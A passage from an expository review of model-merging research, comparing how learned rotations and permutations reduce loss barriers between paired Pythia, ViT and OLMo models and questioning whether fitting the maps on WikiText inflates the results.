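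The models in each pair had different training histories. For each Pythia size, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the Pile with duplicates removed. In each vision transformer pair, one model was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, while the other was trained only on ImageNet. The Hugging Face models were trained on different text collections, FineWeb-Edu and the Pile. The OLMo pair consists of OLMo-7B and a released twin.

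Li and Shen don't say whether the models in a pair started from the same random weights. If they did, some neurons might have kept corresponding positions, which would make alignment easier than for fully independent runs. The high barriers under plain averaging don't rule out a shared start, since Frankle and colleagues found that a shared start alone didn't keep larger image classifiers connected. Theus and colleagues used different seeds, so their experiments are clearer evidence about independent training.

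To see how much the maps inside the heads contribute, Li and Shen removed them in turn and repeated the training.

| Maps trained | ViT-Base | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Without the QK maps | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Without the OV maps | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| Without either | 1.48 | 0.37 |

The OV maps matter more than the QK maps in both models. For Pythia-160M, the QK maps make no difference to the barrier, perhaps partly because Pythia's rotary position embeddings restrict them. As in the experiments by Tran and colleagues, rotations gave most of the benefit. Allowing only rotations inside the heads raised the barrier for ViT-Base from 0.82 to just 0.88.

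### Fitting the maps to the loss

Every rotated copy of model B computes the same function, so we can't use that function to determine which copy will average well with model A. Learned matching chooses a copy by measuring the averaged network's loss on data. A low barrier after this search shows that a good copy exists, but not that we could have found it using only the two networks' functions or the similarity of their weights.

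Learned rotations may beat learned permutations partly because they have more freedom to adjust and can fit the loss much more closely. A rotation of a 256-dimensional stream has 32,640 free angles, while choosing one of the stream's 256! possible orders takes only about 1,700 bits, the size of 53 32-bit numbers. ViT-Base has the same stream width and number of heads as GPT-2 small, so its rotation and head maps also have about 1.5 million free numbers in total, equal to 1.7 percent of the number of weights in its attention and feed-forward matrices.

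Two results from Theus and colleagues suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Rotations also helped far more than permutations in weight matching, which never uses the loss. And when learned matching started from the weight-matching solution, the barrier disappeared within one or two epochs, whereas without that starting point a barrier remained after 15 epochs, even though the same maps could vary. The weights of these small models therefore contain information about how to align them, though the search from the other starting point may also have got stuck.

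This argument is much weaker for the public checkpoints. Weight matching barely lowered the barriers and sometimes raised them, so almost all the improvement came from fitting the loss. The pairs differ from the small models in size, training data and length of training, and the experiments don't show which of these makes weight matching fail.

The fitting also seems to do more than align the models. The two Pythia-160M models have perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7 on WikiText, but a tenth of the way along the path from each end, perplexity drops to 45.4 and 47.8. Averaging can lower the loss by making a model less overconfident, as it did on MNIST. Another likely cause is that Li and Shen trained the maps on about 400 million tokens from WikiText, while the original models had learned from the much broader Pile. The maps may therefore have adapted the mixed models to WikiText's style and subject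 matter.

If so, comparing the middle of the path with the unadapted originals understates the barrier. For Pythia-160M, the highest loss is about 0.57 above the average loss at the two low points near the ends, while the reported barrier is 0.18. For Pythia-6.9B, the corresponding figures are 0.48 and 0.18.

Li and Shen found a similar pattern on other tasks. On SciQ, a science test, the original Pythia-410M answered 81.5 percent of the questions correctly and the merged model 60.0 percent, compared with 31.5 percent for plain averaging. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the original scored 66.4 percent and the merged model 55.7 percent, hardly better than the 55.4 percent from plain averaging. Li and Shen think training the maps on more data might preserve more of these abilities.

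Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report testing learned rotations on networks that weren't used to fit them, as other researchers did with the permutations between VGG-16 networks. Without such a test, we can't tell whether a learned rotation reflects a lasting correspondence between two models or only makes one particular average of their weights perform well.
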